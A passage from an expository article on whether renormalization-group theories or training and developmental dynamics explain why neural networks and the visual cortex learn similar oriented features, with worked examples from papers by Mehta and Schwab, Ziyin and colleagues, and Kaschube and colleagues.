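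Later work extended the idea. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* suggests that a shared coding strategy could also help explain the statistics of spontaneous activity beyond the retina. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* replaces efficient coding with a search for features that change slowly over time, and obtains counterparts of complex cells, which respond to an edge at a given angle even if its position shifts slightly. As with photographs, we therefore can't infer the learning objective from the features.

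So far, innate learning has only been shown to be possible. As Albert and colleagues acknowledge, earlier models had already produced V1-like responses before visual experience, either from chemical guidance of growing fibres or from the pairwise correlations of spontaneous activity combined with extra developmental constraints. Innate tuning is therefore consistent with all of these accounts. A better test would adapt Ingrosso and Goldt's control by removing the waves' sharp fronts while preserving their pairwise correlations. Efficient coding would then lose the statistics that favour oriented filters, whereas a model based on pairwise correlations should be unaffected.

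Local filters seem to develop from both photographs and retinal waves, which have little in common. They don't develop from Gaussian images with exactly the same covariance as the photographs, even though these match the photographs much more closely than the waves do by the usual second-order measures. That such different inputs work might seem to favour the fixed-point explanation, but if renormalization is responsible, a theory of it would have to derive why replacing photographs with waves is an irrelevant change while removing the edges is a relevant one.

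## Does any renormalization-group theory of neural networks predict which features are learned?

Physicists have built several renormalization-group theories of neural networks, but none predicts oriented filters, and the reasons vary by theory. The theories differ in what they coarse-grain, what they treat as scale, whether the flow has a fixed point, and which quantity is universal. For a fixed point to explain why different networks learn similar features, the universal quantity would have to determine the shape of the filters.

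### Hidden units as coarse spins

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, translated a renormalization method for magnets into the language of restricted Boltzmann machines, which were an early building block of deep learning. A restricted Boltzmann machine has visible units v, which hold the data, and hidden units h. All units are binary, and connections run only between the two layers. Each joint state has a probability proportional to exp(−E), where

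E(v, h) = Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ cᵢvᵢ

Summing over the hidden states gives the machine's distribution over the data. Training adjusts w, b and c to bring this distribution close to the true one. Training a second machine on the hidden activity of the first, a third on that of the second, and so on, produces a deep network.

The renormalization method comes from the physicist Leo Kadanoff. It starts with spins v whose Hamiltonian is H(v), so that each arrangement has a probability proportional to exp(−H). It then adds a smaller number of coarse spins h, couples them to the original ones through an adjustable function T(v, h), and sums over the original spins:

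exp(−H′(h)) = Σ exp[T(v, h) − H(v)]

Here the sum runs over all states of v, and H′ is the Hamiltonian of the coarse spins. The method sets T to minimize the change in the free energy, −ln Σ exp(−H).

Mehta and Schwab connected the two by setting T(v, h) = H(v) − E(v, h). The exponent on the right-hand side becomes −E(v, h), so H′ is exactly the Hamiltonian of the machine's hidden units. If T also satisfies the trace condition,

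Σ exp[T(v, h)] = 1 for every v

where the sum runs over the hidden states, then the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly.

The mapping is exact, but it doesn't determine the weights. One can define T this way for a machine with random weights as easily as for a trained one, and Mehta and Schwab note that the correspondence holds for any form of the energy E. They also point out that Kadanoff's method chooses parameters by minimizing the change in free energy, while machine learning usually minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

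Mehta and Schwab built a deep network by hand for the one-dimensional Ising chain. Each layer keeps every second spin of the layer below, so depth corresponds to scale, and the coupling shrinks from layer to layer as in the earlier calculation for the chain. They did not train the network, and they acknowledge that it contains no information about half of the visible spins.

Mehta and Schwab trained a network with four layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on the two-dimensional Ising model, at a coupling of 0.408, which is slightly too weak for the spins to line up over long distances. After training, each hidden unit depended mainly on a compact block of spins, and the blocks were larger in higher layers. The 25 units in the top layer were enough to reconstruct the rough layout of a 40-by-40 sample. This resembles Kadanoff's coarse-graining, in which a single spin stands for a small block,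 and Mehta and Schwab suggest that the network organized itself to carry it out.

Mehta and Schwab's theory comes closer than the others to predicting a receptive field, but its fields are local blocks rather than stripes. Their locality also has a simpler explanation, based on input statistics and a constraint on the weights. Mehta and Schwab penalized the total size of the weights strongly enough to prevent every hidden unit from connecting to every spin. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a unit with only a few strong connections captures the most shared variation if they all lead to the same neighbourhood. Lufkin and colleagues' theory likewise predicts local filters for pixels with two equally common values, without any coarse-graining.

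Mehta and Schwab also didn't calculate how the couplings change from layer to layer in the trained network. Their experiment shows blocks of increasing size, but it doesn't show a flow towards a fixed point. They warn that physicists usually apply the renormalization group to systems with many symmetries, which deep learning data often lack.

### A dispute about what makes it renormalization

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that a machine can preserve the free energy without learning the data. Their counterexample works even for a single visible spin that is up half of the time. If H = 0 for both states, exp(−H) sums to 2. We can then add a hidden spin and choose the joint energies so that the states with the visible spin up have a total weight of 1.5 and the others a total weight of 0.5. The weights still sum to 2, so the free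 energy is the same, but the visible spin is now up 75% of the time. Lin and colleagues showed that even the derivatives of the free energy can agree in such cases. Physicists calculate magnetization and other large-scale quantities from these derivatives, so a coarse-graining can reproduce all of these quantities correctly and still misrepresent the individual spins.

Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the trace condition, which is stronger than equality of free energies. The counterexample above violates this condition because the sum in it is 1.5 when the visible spin is up and 0.5 when it is down, instead of 1 in both cases. The 2014 paper had presented the two conditions as equivalent, which they attributed to a typographical error.

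Lin and colleagues accepted the clarification but still denied that such a machine performs renormalization. The trace condition holds automatically for two systems that don't interact, so a hidden layer that ignores the data would satisfy it. They also argued that every renormalization scheme requires choosing beforehand which features matter. A physicist might choose the magnetization and check that coarse-graining preserves it, but a network learning from unlabelled data isn't told which features to preserve. They therefore regarded renormalization as a special case of supervised learning.

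Schwab and Mehta are right about the counterexample, but they don't answer the objection about relevance, which matters more for explaining convergent features. Without a rule for what coarse-graining must preserve, the mapping can't predict that networks will keep edges and discard other regularities. Lin and colleagues' account of why networks learn so well is closer to the shared-statistics explanation. They argue that the processes that generate natural data tend to be local, symmetric and hierarchical, and that networks can represent such processes with few parameters.

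### Modes of the data as momenta

A later theory does calculate which changes are relevant. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) describe a trained network by the function f(x) it computes. They assume that training adds random noise to gradient descent and penalizes large weights, so repeated runs give a distribution of functions. In the limit of infinite width, this distribution is a Gaussian process.

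The Gaussian process depends on a kernel K(x, y), the covariance between a network's outputs for inputs x and y when its weights are random. Much as the covariance matrix of image patches has principal components, the kernel has eigenfunctions φₖ(x), or modes. Its eigenvalues λₖ measure how strongly the outputs of random networks vary along each mode. Any function is then a weighted sum of modes, f = Σ fₖφₖ. After training, a set of coefficients fₖ has a probability proportional to

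exp[−½ Σ fₖ²/λₖ − (P/2κ) Σ (fₖ − yₖ)²]

where P is the number of training examples, yₖ are the coefficients of the function to be learned, and κ sets the strength of the noise and regularization. The first term favours functions made of modes with large eigenvalues, and the second favours functions close to the target. On average, the trained network has

fₖ = yₖ · λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P)

It learns a mode almost completely if λₖ is much larger than κ/P, and hardly at all if λₖ is much smaller.

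For many real datasets and kernels, the eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ ∝ k^(−1−α). If we set the constant of proportionality to 1, a mode is half learned when k equals

k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

For P/κ = 10,000, this cutoff is 100 when α = 1 and about 464 when α = 0.5. The change from learned to unlearned modes is gradual:

| Mode k | Share learned, α = 1 | Share learned, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
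| 10 | 99% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 464 | 4% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 24% |

The number k can be treated as momentum, which corresponds to spatial frequency in a field theory. When α = 1, the first term in the exponent is proportional to Σ k²fₖ², the usual form for a field whose components have momentum k. Modes with high k then correspond to fine detail, so Peraza Coppola and colleagues remove them first.

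Suppose there are 10,000 modes, with α = 1 and P/κ = 10,000. The first renormalization step might sum over all possible values of the coefficients for modes 1,001 to 10,000, leaving 1,000 modes. Rescaling then multiplies the remaining mode numbers by 10, so that they again run up to 10,000, and adjusts the size of f so that the first term keeps its form. This multiplies P/κ by 10^(1+α), or 100. A second step leaves the original modes 1 to 100 and raises P/κ to 100 million. Peraza Coppola and colleagues stop the flow there, because the cutoff k_P now equals 10,000 in the new numbering and only learnable modes remain.

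### From scaling intervals to a fixed point

The Gaussian description is exact only for infinitely wide networks and a squared-error loss. Finite width adds a further term to the exponent, and so can a different loss function. Peraza Coppola and colleagues approximate this term as proportional to

PU [Σ (fₖ − yₖ)²]²

where U is the strength of the interaction between modes. In an ordinary field theory, such a perturbation has one scaling dimension γ: reducing the number of modes by a factor ℓ multiplies its effect by ℓ^γ.

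In a network, different effects of the same interaction can scale differently. The modes are discrete, and the interaction contains pairs of factors that refer to the same mode. A correction that links the two factors in a pair removes one sum over modes, and with it one power of ℓ. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore replace the scaling dimension with a scaling interval, from γ − 1 to γ. They find γ = 2β, where β describes how quickly the target function falls off, as yₖ² ∝ k^(−1−β). For α = 1 and β = 2, the interval runs from 3 to 4, so halving the number of modes multiplies the interaction's first-order effects by between 8 and 16.

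The interaction is therefore relevant as one moves towards the learnable modes. Universality is still possible because more training data raise the cutoff k_P, so fewer modes have to be removed and the interaction grows less before the flow stops. As P increases, networks with different values of U come to behave like the same Gaussian process. This Gaussian process is the theory's fixed point, and it lies at the high-k end of the flow, so physicists would call it an ultraviolet fixed point. The theory has no counterpart of the Wilson-Fisher fixed point, which governs the magnetic transition in three dimensions, because its flow equations depend explicitly on how far the coarse-graining has gone.

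The universal quantities are learning curves, which show how the loss falls as the number of training examples grows. One part of the loss comes from the average difference between the network's output and the target. In the Gaussian process, its leading term falls as

(P/κ)^(−β/(1+α))

For the values α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues used in their simulations, the exponent is −0.25. Ten times as much data reduces this term by a factor of 1.8 and the corrections due to U by factors of 2.6 and 3.2, so the corrections become a smaller share of the loss. But the corrections shrink only as power laws and could still be noticeable for any realistic amount of data.

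Peraza Coppola and colleagues tested the flow by comparing simulated systems with 1,000 and 500 training examples. With the same κ and U, the smaller system made larger errors on the modes that both contained. When they used the flow equations to recalculate κ and U for the smaller system, its errors on those modes matched the larger system's. So the renormalization group works, at least under the theory's assumptions. The theory requires strong regularization, ignores variation between random samples of training data, and has not yet been compared with real networks.

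### Universal learning curves without universal filters

The exponents of the learning curve are universal in a limited sense. The network's width and the details of the loss affect U, whose influence fades, but the data and the architecture set α. Networks with α = 1 and α = 0.5 both approach a Gaussian process but keep different exponents. If training on photographs and on retinal waves gave different values of α, nothing in this theory would remove the difference.

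The theory also takes the modes φₖ as given. The data and the architecture determine them before coarse-graining begins, and the flow only removes and renumbers them. For example, if a linear network computes one weighted sum, f(x) = w · x, its modes are the principal components of the images, which are roughly waves across the whole patch, and fₖ is proportional to the component of the filter w along the kth wave. According to the formula for the average fₖ, training multiplies each component of the ideal filter for the task by λₖ/(λₖ + κ/P). Fine waves have little variance in natural images, so the learned filter is a blurred copy of the ideal one and would be an edge detector only if the ideal filter was one.

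Adding the interaction doesn't change this conclusion, because the interaction depends only on the total squared error. That total is the same however the error is divided among the waves, so the interaction can't favour the phase alignment that makes an edge.

At the fixed point, the network's hidden layers don't adapt to the data, and training is equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel. Earlier work cited by Peraza Coppola and colleagues found that corrections to this Gaussian process limit capture the leading effects of feature learning. So in their theory, feature learning enters through corrections that fade as the amount of data grows. This makes the Gaussian process a poor candidate for a fixed point with Gabor-like filters. The theory assumes weak interactions, though, so it doesn't imply that real networks stop learning features once they have enough examples.

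### Deep layers trained on broader data

Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute abstraction*, looked instead for a fixed point in deep layers. They treat a representation as a probability distribution over strings of n binary features, ordered from coarse to fine. They suggest that when the training data become more varied, a layer of limited capacity has to give up fine distinctions to make room for coarser ones. For example, a representation of Earth's animals might lose the difference between whales and dolphins if it had to include animals from many planets.

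Their renormalization step turns this idea into a calculation:

1. Add a new feature at the coarse end, which is on or off with equal probability whatever the other features are.
2. With probability q, switch all the features off.
3. Discard the finest feature.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues choose q so that the entropy of the representation stays the same. Discarding the finest feature is the coarse-graining step, and the other operations serve as rescaling by restoring what that step removed. They show that repeated coarse-graining would lead to a trivial distribution without new information at each step.

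With two features and q held at 0.5, after two steps both features are off with probability 0.6875, and only the coarse one is on with probability 0.1875. The two states in which the fine feature is on have a probability of 0.0625 each. Further steps don't change these probabilities. The starting distribution doesn't affect them either, because each step discards one of the original features, and after two steps neither is left. With n features, this takes n steps. Orientale Caputo and colleagues readjust q as they go, but prove that the fixed point is still unique for a given entropy.

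For any n, the fixed point consists of the n coarsest features of the Hierarchical Feature Model, which has infinitely many features. In this model, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−g·m), where m is the position of the finest feature that is on and g is a constant. The probability does not depend on which features the positions stand for.

The fixed point does not depend on the data because the transformation replaces the data's features with random ones. Orientale Caputo and colleagues tested whether training on broader data has a similar effect in two kinds of network.

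Orientale Caputo and colleagues first tested deep belief networks, which are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines like Mehta and Schwab's, with ten hidden layers. They trained them on increasingly broad datasets, starting with sets such as shifted and rotated images of the digit 2, then adding the other digits, letters, clothing and finally small photographs. For each layer from the fifth to the ninth, they measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence per unit between the layer's distribution and the best-fitting Hierarchical Feature Model. The divergence generally fell when depth and the breadth of the data increased together. At a fixed depth, however, it first fell and then rose as the data broadened. In one series, adding the photographs made the representation collapse.

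The second kind were autoencoders, which compress an image into a few variables and then reconstruct it. They approached the fixed point more consistently. With 12 compressed variables, the divergence fell both as layers were added and as the data became broader. In a network with six hidden layers trained on digits, letters and clothing, the ten most common states were also the ten most probable states of the fixed point.

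The fitting procedure makes this agreement somewhat less impressive. Nothing in the network identifies the coarsest variable, so Orientale Caputo and colleagues searched for the ordering that fitted best, and 12 variables have about 479 million possible orderings. The fitted g also moved towards ln 2, where the fixed-point distribution is uniform, so part of the trend could mean only that broader data made the network use its states more evenly. The match between the most common states suggests that this is not the full explanation.

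Even a perfect match would not determine which filters a network learns. Orientale Caputo and colleagues set aside what each feature represents, and contrast their approach with the study of tuning to edges or faces. All the data-specific information remains in the weights that connect the deep layer to the image. Two networks could have the same distribution of deep states while one detected edges and the other something else.

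Their experiments also leave out the layers where oriented filters usually form, because they couldn't reliably estimate the distributions of the first four layers. Training those layers doesn't seem to require broad data, since Asano and colleagues trained a good first layer on one photograph. If this fixed point does describe a real convergence, it differs from the similarity between AlexNet's first layer and V1.

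### The problem of defining scale

The theories differ even in what they mean by scale:

| | Mehta and Schwab | Peraza Coppola and colleagues | Orientale Caputo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is coarse-grained | Units of the layer below | Modes with small eigenvalues | The finest features of a deep layer |
| Scale | Depth in the network | Rank of a mode | Level of detail of a feature |
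| Fixed point | Independent spins, for the Ising chain | Gaussian process | Hierarchical Feature Model |
| Universal quantity | None derived for trained networks | Learning curves, for given α and β | Distribution of a deep layer's states |

These scales can rank the same feature differently. A short vertical edge is a fine detail when measured in pixels and an early-stage feature when measured by depth. In a linear network, it has no single rank among the modes because it combines waves of many frequencies. Removing the high-rank modes would blur the edge rather than keep or discard it whole.

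Greenspan and colleagues make this problem central to their research programme, which they call scale-aware interpretability. They aim to describe a network at an adjustable resolution and to bound the effect of whatever the description omits. They distinguish implicit renormalization, which a network might carry out through its training and computation, from explicit renormalization, which a researcher applies afterwards to analyse the network. Their clearest example of the implicit kind is diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Added noise hides fine texture before it hides the overall composition, so the noise level provides a natural scale. Even in this case, they see only a resemblance to renormalization in physics.

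For most networks the choice of scale is less obvious. Greenspan and colleagues don't accept width, learning rate or the number of training examples as scales, because these set the conditions under which a network learns, whereas a scale has to order the network's features from fine to coarse. A scheme also has to define which components are close to each other. These could be neighbouring pixels in an image, or inputs that are similar under the kernel in a network. If the definition is wrong, coarse-graining may produce a description in which everything interacts with everything else.

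Rescaling is another difficulty because the quantities in a neural network have no units. In physics, units constrain how a quantity changes when the unit of length changes. Greenspan and colleagues think the principles that should replace units in neural networks are still unknown. Peraza Coppola and colleagues chose their rescaling to preserve the first term of their formula. That is a reasonable convention for networks close to a Gaussian process, but it doesn't provide a way to compare the filters of AlexNet with the receptive fields of a monkey.

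Greenspan and colleagues most want to guarantee separation of scales, meaning that changes confined to the discarded details alter a chosen behaviour by no more than a known amount. This guarantee could be useful for studying convergent features even if no fixed point existed. For example, one could calculate how much orientation tuning can change when the finest details of the images or the weights change. Greenspan and colleagues expect to prove such limits first in toy models whose data have a known hierarchy. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, which shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour, so a detail with a small effect at one step can't always be ignored.

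Greenspan and colleagues are more doubtful about universality and don't expect it in a generic network, where the necessary fixed points may not exist. Even if the fixed points exist, they consider it unclear how close a representation must be to one to belong to its universality class, and whether further training or different settings would move it out of that class. They think genuine universality might occur in a few cases, including the infinite-width Gaussian process, in which the hidden layers learn no features.

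## Can the dynamics of learning or development make the details irrelevant?

Details can also become irrelevant without any coarse-graining, because a system's dynamics can erase the effect of its starting point. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and training minimizes (w − 2)². With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between w and 2 by 0.8, so the weight converges to 2 whether it starts at 0 or at 10. The value 2 is a fixed point of training, and the difference between the two runs shrinks over time rather than with scale.

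Training doesn't always erase the effect of the starting weights. If we replace w with a product of two weights, ab, and minimize (ab − 2)² by gradient descent in very small steps, a² − b² stays constant. A network that starts at a = b = 1 ends at a = b = √2, while one that starts at a = √3 and b = 0 ends at a = 2 and b = 1. Both reach zero error, but with different weights. A theory of convergence through training therefore has to explain which details survive.

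### Two inputs and two learning rates

In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) derived a theory in which a network's architecture enters only through a few constants. They split the network at a hidden layer into two smooth functions, an encoder that turns an input into a hidden representation and a decoder that turns the representation into an output. If two inputs have nearby representations, each function is roughly linear near them, so a single matrix can describe how that function maps the difference between them.

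In a real network, training changes the weights, and how this affects these two matrices depends on the architecture. Van Rossem and Saxe assume that in a large and flexible network, gradient descent acts on the matrices directly, with effective learning rates 1/τ_h for the encoder and 1/τ_y for the decoder. This assumption removes the architecture from the theory. They don't derive it, so experiments have to justify it.

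Let X be the distance between the two inputs and Y the distance between their targets. Let H be the squared distance between their hidden representations and P the squared distance between the network's outputs. If the representations only move directly towards or away from each other, then

dH/dt = −w · X²/τ_h

d(P/H)/dt = −w/τ_y

where w is negative while the outputs are too close together and zero once they match the targets. Both equations contain w, so we can eliminate it, which leaves a quantity that training doesn't change:

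P/H − (τ_h/τ_y) · H/X² = constant

If the initial weights are small, both terms on the left start near zero, and so the constant is close to zero. At the end of training the outputs fit the targets, so P = Y². Solving for H gives

H = √(τ_y/τ_h) · X · Y

If two inputs are a distance of 2 apart and their targets are a distance of 3 apart, the final squared distance between their representations is 6 when the learning rates are equal. If τ_y were four times τ_h, it would be 12, and all the other squared distances would double too. Two architectures with different effective rates should therefore learn the same pattern of distances at different scales. Two inputs with the same target have Y = 0, so their representations should merge.

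With large initial weights the constant is no longer negligible, and the solution becomes

H = A/2 + √(A²/4 + (τ_y/τ_h) · X²Y²)

where A = H₀ − (τ_y/τ_h) · X² · P₀/H₀, and H₀ and P₀ are the starting values. Take the same two inputs with equal learning rates, and let P₀ equal H₀. A network that starts with H₀ = 20 finishes at H = 18, and one that starts with H₀ = 13 finishes at H = 12. If the two targets were identical, the networks would finish at 16 and 9 instead of merging the representations. The random starting weights now largely determine the result. Researchers call this the lazy regime, and they call learning from small weights, where the data shape the representation, the rich regime.

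Van Rossem and Saxe first trained networks on just two data points. Their standard network had 20 layers of 500 units, and they also tried a convolutional network, a shallow one, a narrow one, one with connections that skip layers, and several nonlinearities. After they fitted the two effective rates for each network, the theory closely matched the learning curves. Four slightly altered versions of the equations fitted the standard network between 3 and 18 times worse, so the two adjustable constants alone don't explain the fit. But the architecture stopped mattering only after they also chose the scale of the initial weights separately for each network to put it in the rich regime.

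On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Van Rossem and Saxe compared the predicted and learned distances between 100 images. The correlation was 0.70, or 0.51 when they left out pairs showing the same digit. This is a moderate success, since the theory describes two points in isolation and MNIST has tens of thousands. The pairwise predictions can contradict one another by placing image A near B and B near C, but A far from C. They corrected for this with an averaging method that they call somewhat arbitrary.

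Other tests show that architecture and the training method can still matter. In the XOR task, which has four inputs and two targets, the theory predicts that both pairs of inputs that share a target will merge. Both pairs merged in the 20-layer network, but only one did in a two-layer network. When Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, replaced plain gradient descent, the theory no longer matched the learning curves well, although the final distances still resembled its predictions.

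The theory also fails in the early layers, where Gabor-like filters form. In the standard network, it was accurate only in the second half of the layers. Small initial weights bring representations closer together with each layer, so they begin training close enough for the linear approximation only in the later layers. Even if the theory worked in the first layer, it would predict only the distances between representations, and rotating a set of filters among themselves leaves these distances unchanged.

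Van Rossem and Saxe call the shared behaviour universal, but their result is a fixed point of training, the only stable one in their equations. No step in their theory removes fine detail and rescales what remains. In the RG theory of learning curves, the influence of a network's details fades as the training set grows. In Van Rossem and Saxe's theory, that influence never fades, but it can only multiply every squared distance by the same factor. The pattern of distances comes from the inputs and the targets, so the theory helps the shared-statistics explanation by showing how quite different networks could extract the same structure from the same data.

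### How noise can align two networks

Van Rossem and Saxe's theory leaves out the randomness of training. According to Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, that randomness is what makes networks forget their starting weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and takes steps of finite size. To a first approximation, this is equivalent to taking infinitesimal steps on a modified loss:

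F = L + (η/4) · E‖g‖²

Here L is the ordinary loss, η is the learning rate, and E‖g‖² is the average squared length of the batch gradients. Ziyin and colleagues call E‖g‖² an entropy, by analogy with thermodynamics, and call its effect on the weights an entropic force. When many solutions have the same L, this force pushes the network towards the one with the smallest gradients.

In the earlier example, all pairs of weights with ab = 2 fit equally well. If the labels are noisy, the average squared gradient at these solutions is proportional to a² + b². The entropic force therefore favours a = b = √2 or a = b = −√2, regardless of the initial value of a² − b². Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, would favour the same solutions here, but with more than one feature the two can favour different solutions.

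Two linear networks, A and B, each have one hidden layer and must output the same two features. The features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, and the training labels contain independent noise of unit variance. A receives the features unchanged, but B receives the second one multiplied by 4. If z₁ and z₂ are the input multipliers and u₁ and u₂ are the strengths of the features in the hidden layer, then the first-layer weights are u₁/z₁ and u₂/z₂, and the second-layer weights are 1/u₁ and 1/u₂. The outputs are correct for any u₁ and u₂, so L doesn't determine them.

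The average squared gradient is proportional to

2(u₁² + u₂²) + (z₁² + z₂²)(1/u₁² + 1/u₂²)

and is smallest when u₁ and u₂ both equal [(z₁² + z₂²)/2]^(1/4). Weight decay without noise instead minimizes the sum of the squared weights, which gives u₁ = √z₁ and u₂ = √z₂.

| What selects the solution | Strengths in A's hidden layer | Strengths in B's hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of SGD | 1 and 1 | 1.71 and 1.71 |
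| Weight decay | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

With SGD noise, B's hidden layer is an enlarged copy of A's. With weight decay, B represents the second feature twice as strongly as the first, and no rotation or overall rescaling can turn one layer into the other. The weight-decay solution still depends on how B received its inputs.

Ziyin and colleagues proved a much more general version for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. The two networks may differ in width, depth and starting weights, and each may have its own fixed, invertible matrices before and after the trained layers. They may also receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs. In the limit of a small learning rate, at the global minimum of F, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other up to a rotation and an overall scale. Almost all minima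 of the ordinary loss lack this property.

The proof relies on a symmetry. If we multiply one layer by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse, the network's output stays the same, but the gradients change. The noise term therefore selects particular solutions from the infinitely many that the symmetry connects. But multiplying by a rotation doesn't change the size of the gradients, so the noise can't select one rotation over another.

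Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain the proof in more detail in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* and list ways to break the alignment besides weight decay. One is training in infinitesimal steps without noise, which preserves information about the starting weights, as in the example with a and b. Alignment also fails in general if each network receives extra features that the other lacks, or if their labels are different transformations of the same targets. Finally, training may stop before reaching a global minimum, or the loss may curve too sharply around the aligned solution for steps of finite size to settle there.

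Even without these complications, the theorem applies only to linear networks with label noise that is independent of the input. Ziyin and Chuang state that real models score around 0.2 on a common measure of alignment, where 1 is a perfect match. The experiments in *Neural Thermodynamics* go somewhat beyond the theorem. Two six-layer networks trained on differently transformed MNIST images became aligned at every pair of layers, as did networks with a tanh nonlinearity. Two vision transformers with 86 million and 300 million parameters were also positively aligned, though less so in their first layers than in later ones.

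This makes SGD noise a plausible reason why networks lose their dependence on their starting weights, but a weak explanation for AlexNet's filters. Practitioners commonly train with weight decay, which works against the alignment, so the network settles on a compromise between the two. The solution also depends only on the covariances of the inputs and label noise and on the linear relation between inputs and labels. It includes no higher-order statistics and doesn't determine the rotation of the filters, so it can't distinguish Gabor-like filters from shapeless mixtures of them.

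Ziyin and colleagues use "renormalized" to describe a loss modified to correct for the size and randomness of the training steps. The modification doesn't produce a series of coarser descriptions, as RG does, and the aligned networks are at fixed points of training, not of an RG flow.

### Pinwheels in the visual cortex

The closest biological counterpart concerns how V1 arranges its neurons. In cats, primates and some other mammals, neurons that lie above one another in the cortex prefer similar orientations, and the preferred angle changes gradually along the surface. It returns to the same value after roughly a millimetre, the column spacing Λ. At certain points, called pinwheels, all the orientations meet like the vanes of the toy. The pinwheel density ρ is the average number of pinwheels in an area of Λ². Because ρ has no units, researchers can use it to compare animals with different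 column spacings.

Kaschube, Schnabel and colleagues (2010), in *Universality in the Evolution of Orientation Columns in the Visual Cortex*, compared ferrets, tree shrews and galagos, which are small nocturnal primates. Their lineages separated more than 65 million years ago, yet all three had a pinwheel density close to π. Kaschube and colleagues explained the agreement with a model of self-organization, in which the orientation map forms through interactions between cortical neurons.

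An earlier paper, *Self-Organization and the Selection of Pinwheel Density in Visual Cortical Development* (Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf, 2008), contains the calculation. It describes the map by a complex number z at each point x of the cortex. The size of z measures how sharply the neurons there are tuned, and its angle is twice their preferred orientation, so that orientations of 0 and 180 degrees count as the same. The map develops according to

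∂z/∂t = [r − (k² + ∇²)²]z + (1 − g)|z|²z − (2 − g) ∫ K(y − x)[z(x)|z(y)|² + ½ z̄(x)z(y)²] dy

When r is slightly above zero, the first term makes waves of length Λ = 2π/k grow from an untuned cortex, while much longer or shorter waves die out. The integral represents connections between distant columns. In it, K is a Gaussian of width σ and z̄ is the complex conjugate of z. The parameter g sets the balance between local and long-range interactions, and the long-range ones dominate when g is below 1.

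Three symmetries restrict the possible equations, which must stay the same if we shift the cortex, rotate it, or change every preferred orientation by the same angle. Kaschube and colleagues added a fourth symmetry that prevents the map from settling on just two orientations. Close to r = 0, the wave strengths in every model with the first three symmetries follow equations of the same form, and the model's details affect only the coefficients. If long-range interactions dominate, the stable maps consist of about 2πσ/Λ equally strong waves with the same wavelength and evenly spaced directions. An interaction range of two column spacings gives about 13 waves.

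Pinwheels are the points where z = 0, because no orientation is preferred there. With many waves, the value of z at any point is a sum of many independent contributions, so its distribution is approximately Gaussian. If the waves run equally in all directions, the density of zeros in such a field is the variance of its slope divided by 2π times the variance of its value. For waves of length 1 and a field of unit variance, the slope has a variance of 2π², so

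ρ = 2π²/2π = π

Each of the evenly spaced waves can run in either of two opposite directions, so by chance more may run one way than the other. If ξ measures this imbalance on a scale from 0 to 1, the density becomes

ρ = π · √(1 − 8ξ²/π²)

An imbalance of 0.3 lowers the density only to 3.02. The typical imbalance shrinks as the number of waves grows. In simulations with 8 to 15 waves, the average density was already between 2.9 and 3.2.

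This resembles universality in physics more than the other theories here do, because symmetries determine the form of the equations and a wide range of models gives the same number. But the details are irrelevant because the map is close to the threshold at which it first forms, and Kaschube and colleagues expect them to matter further from it. The mature map is a stable end state of development, the biological equivalent of a training fixed point. Symmetry alone isn't sufficient, since in some competing models the pinwheels gradually annihilate one another and in others they settle into a repeating grid.

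### How constant is the density?

Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture of the Visual Cortex*, analysed the 2010 recordings again and added some from cats:

| Animal | Recordings | Pinwheel density | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 |
| Tree shrew | 26 | 3.08 | 2.99–3.16 |
| Galago | 9 | 3.12 | 2.93–3.27 |
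| Cat | 13 | 3.24 | 3.06–3.42 |
| Ferret reared in the dark | 21 | 3.30 | 3.16–3.42 |

Pinwheel density in dark-reared ferrets is slightly but significantly above π, but still close enough to suggest that it depends little on the images an animal sees. The last common ancestor of these species probably had no orientation columns, so Schottdorf and colleagues think the layout evolved independently in different lineages. The wiring behind the layout also differs between species. In cats, neurons in the layer of V1 that receives input from the LGN are already tuned to orientation, whereas in tree shrews tuning appears only in later layers.

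Schottdorf and colleagues used these data to test a competing explanation, in which the map results from random connections between the retina and the cortex. In this model, a cortical neuron takes its preferred orientation from the positions of a few neighbouring cells in the retina. If those cells form perfect hexagonal grids, the model gives a density of 2√3 (about 3.46). Irregular grids give similar or higher values. The measured densities are lower, so this kind of random wiring can't account for them.

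Meng, Tanaka and Poon (2012) criticized the 2010 paper in *Comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns in the visual cortex"*, conjecturing that pinwheel density depends on body and brain size. If so, the agreement between three fairly small mammals might not extend to larger ones. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012) replied in *Response to comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns"* that their data covered a 40-fold range of body sizes and didn't support the conjecture. They accept that size constrains how the visual cortex evolves, but deny that it determines the layout.

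Later measurements in primates favour the reply. In *Orientation Preference Maps in Microcebus murinus Reveal Size-Invariant Design Principles*, Ho, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) found a density of 3.16 in the mouse lemur, which weighs 60 grams, and 3.24 in macaques, which weigh over a hundred times as much. The 95% intervals were wide (2.85 to 3.38 for the mouse lemur and 2.85 to 3.67 for macaques), so density may still depend weakly on size.

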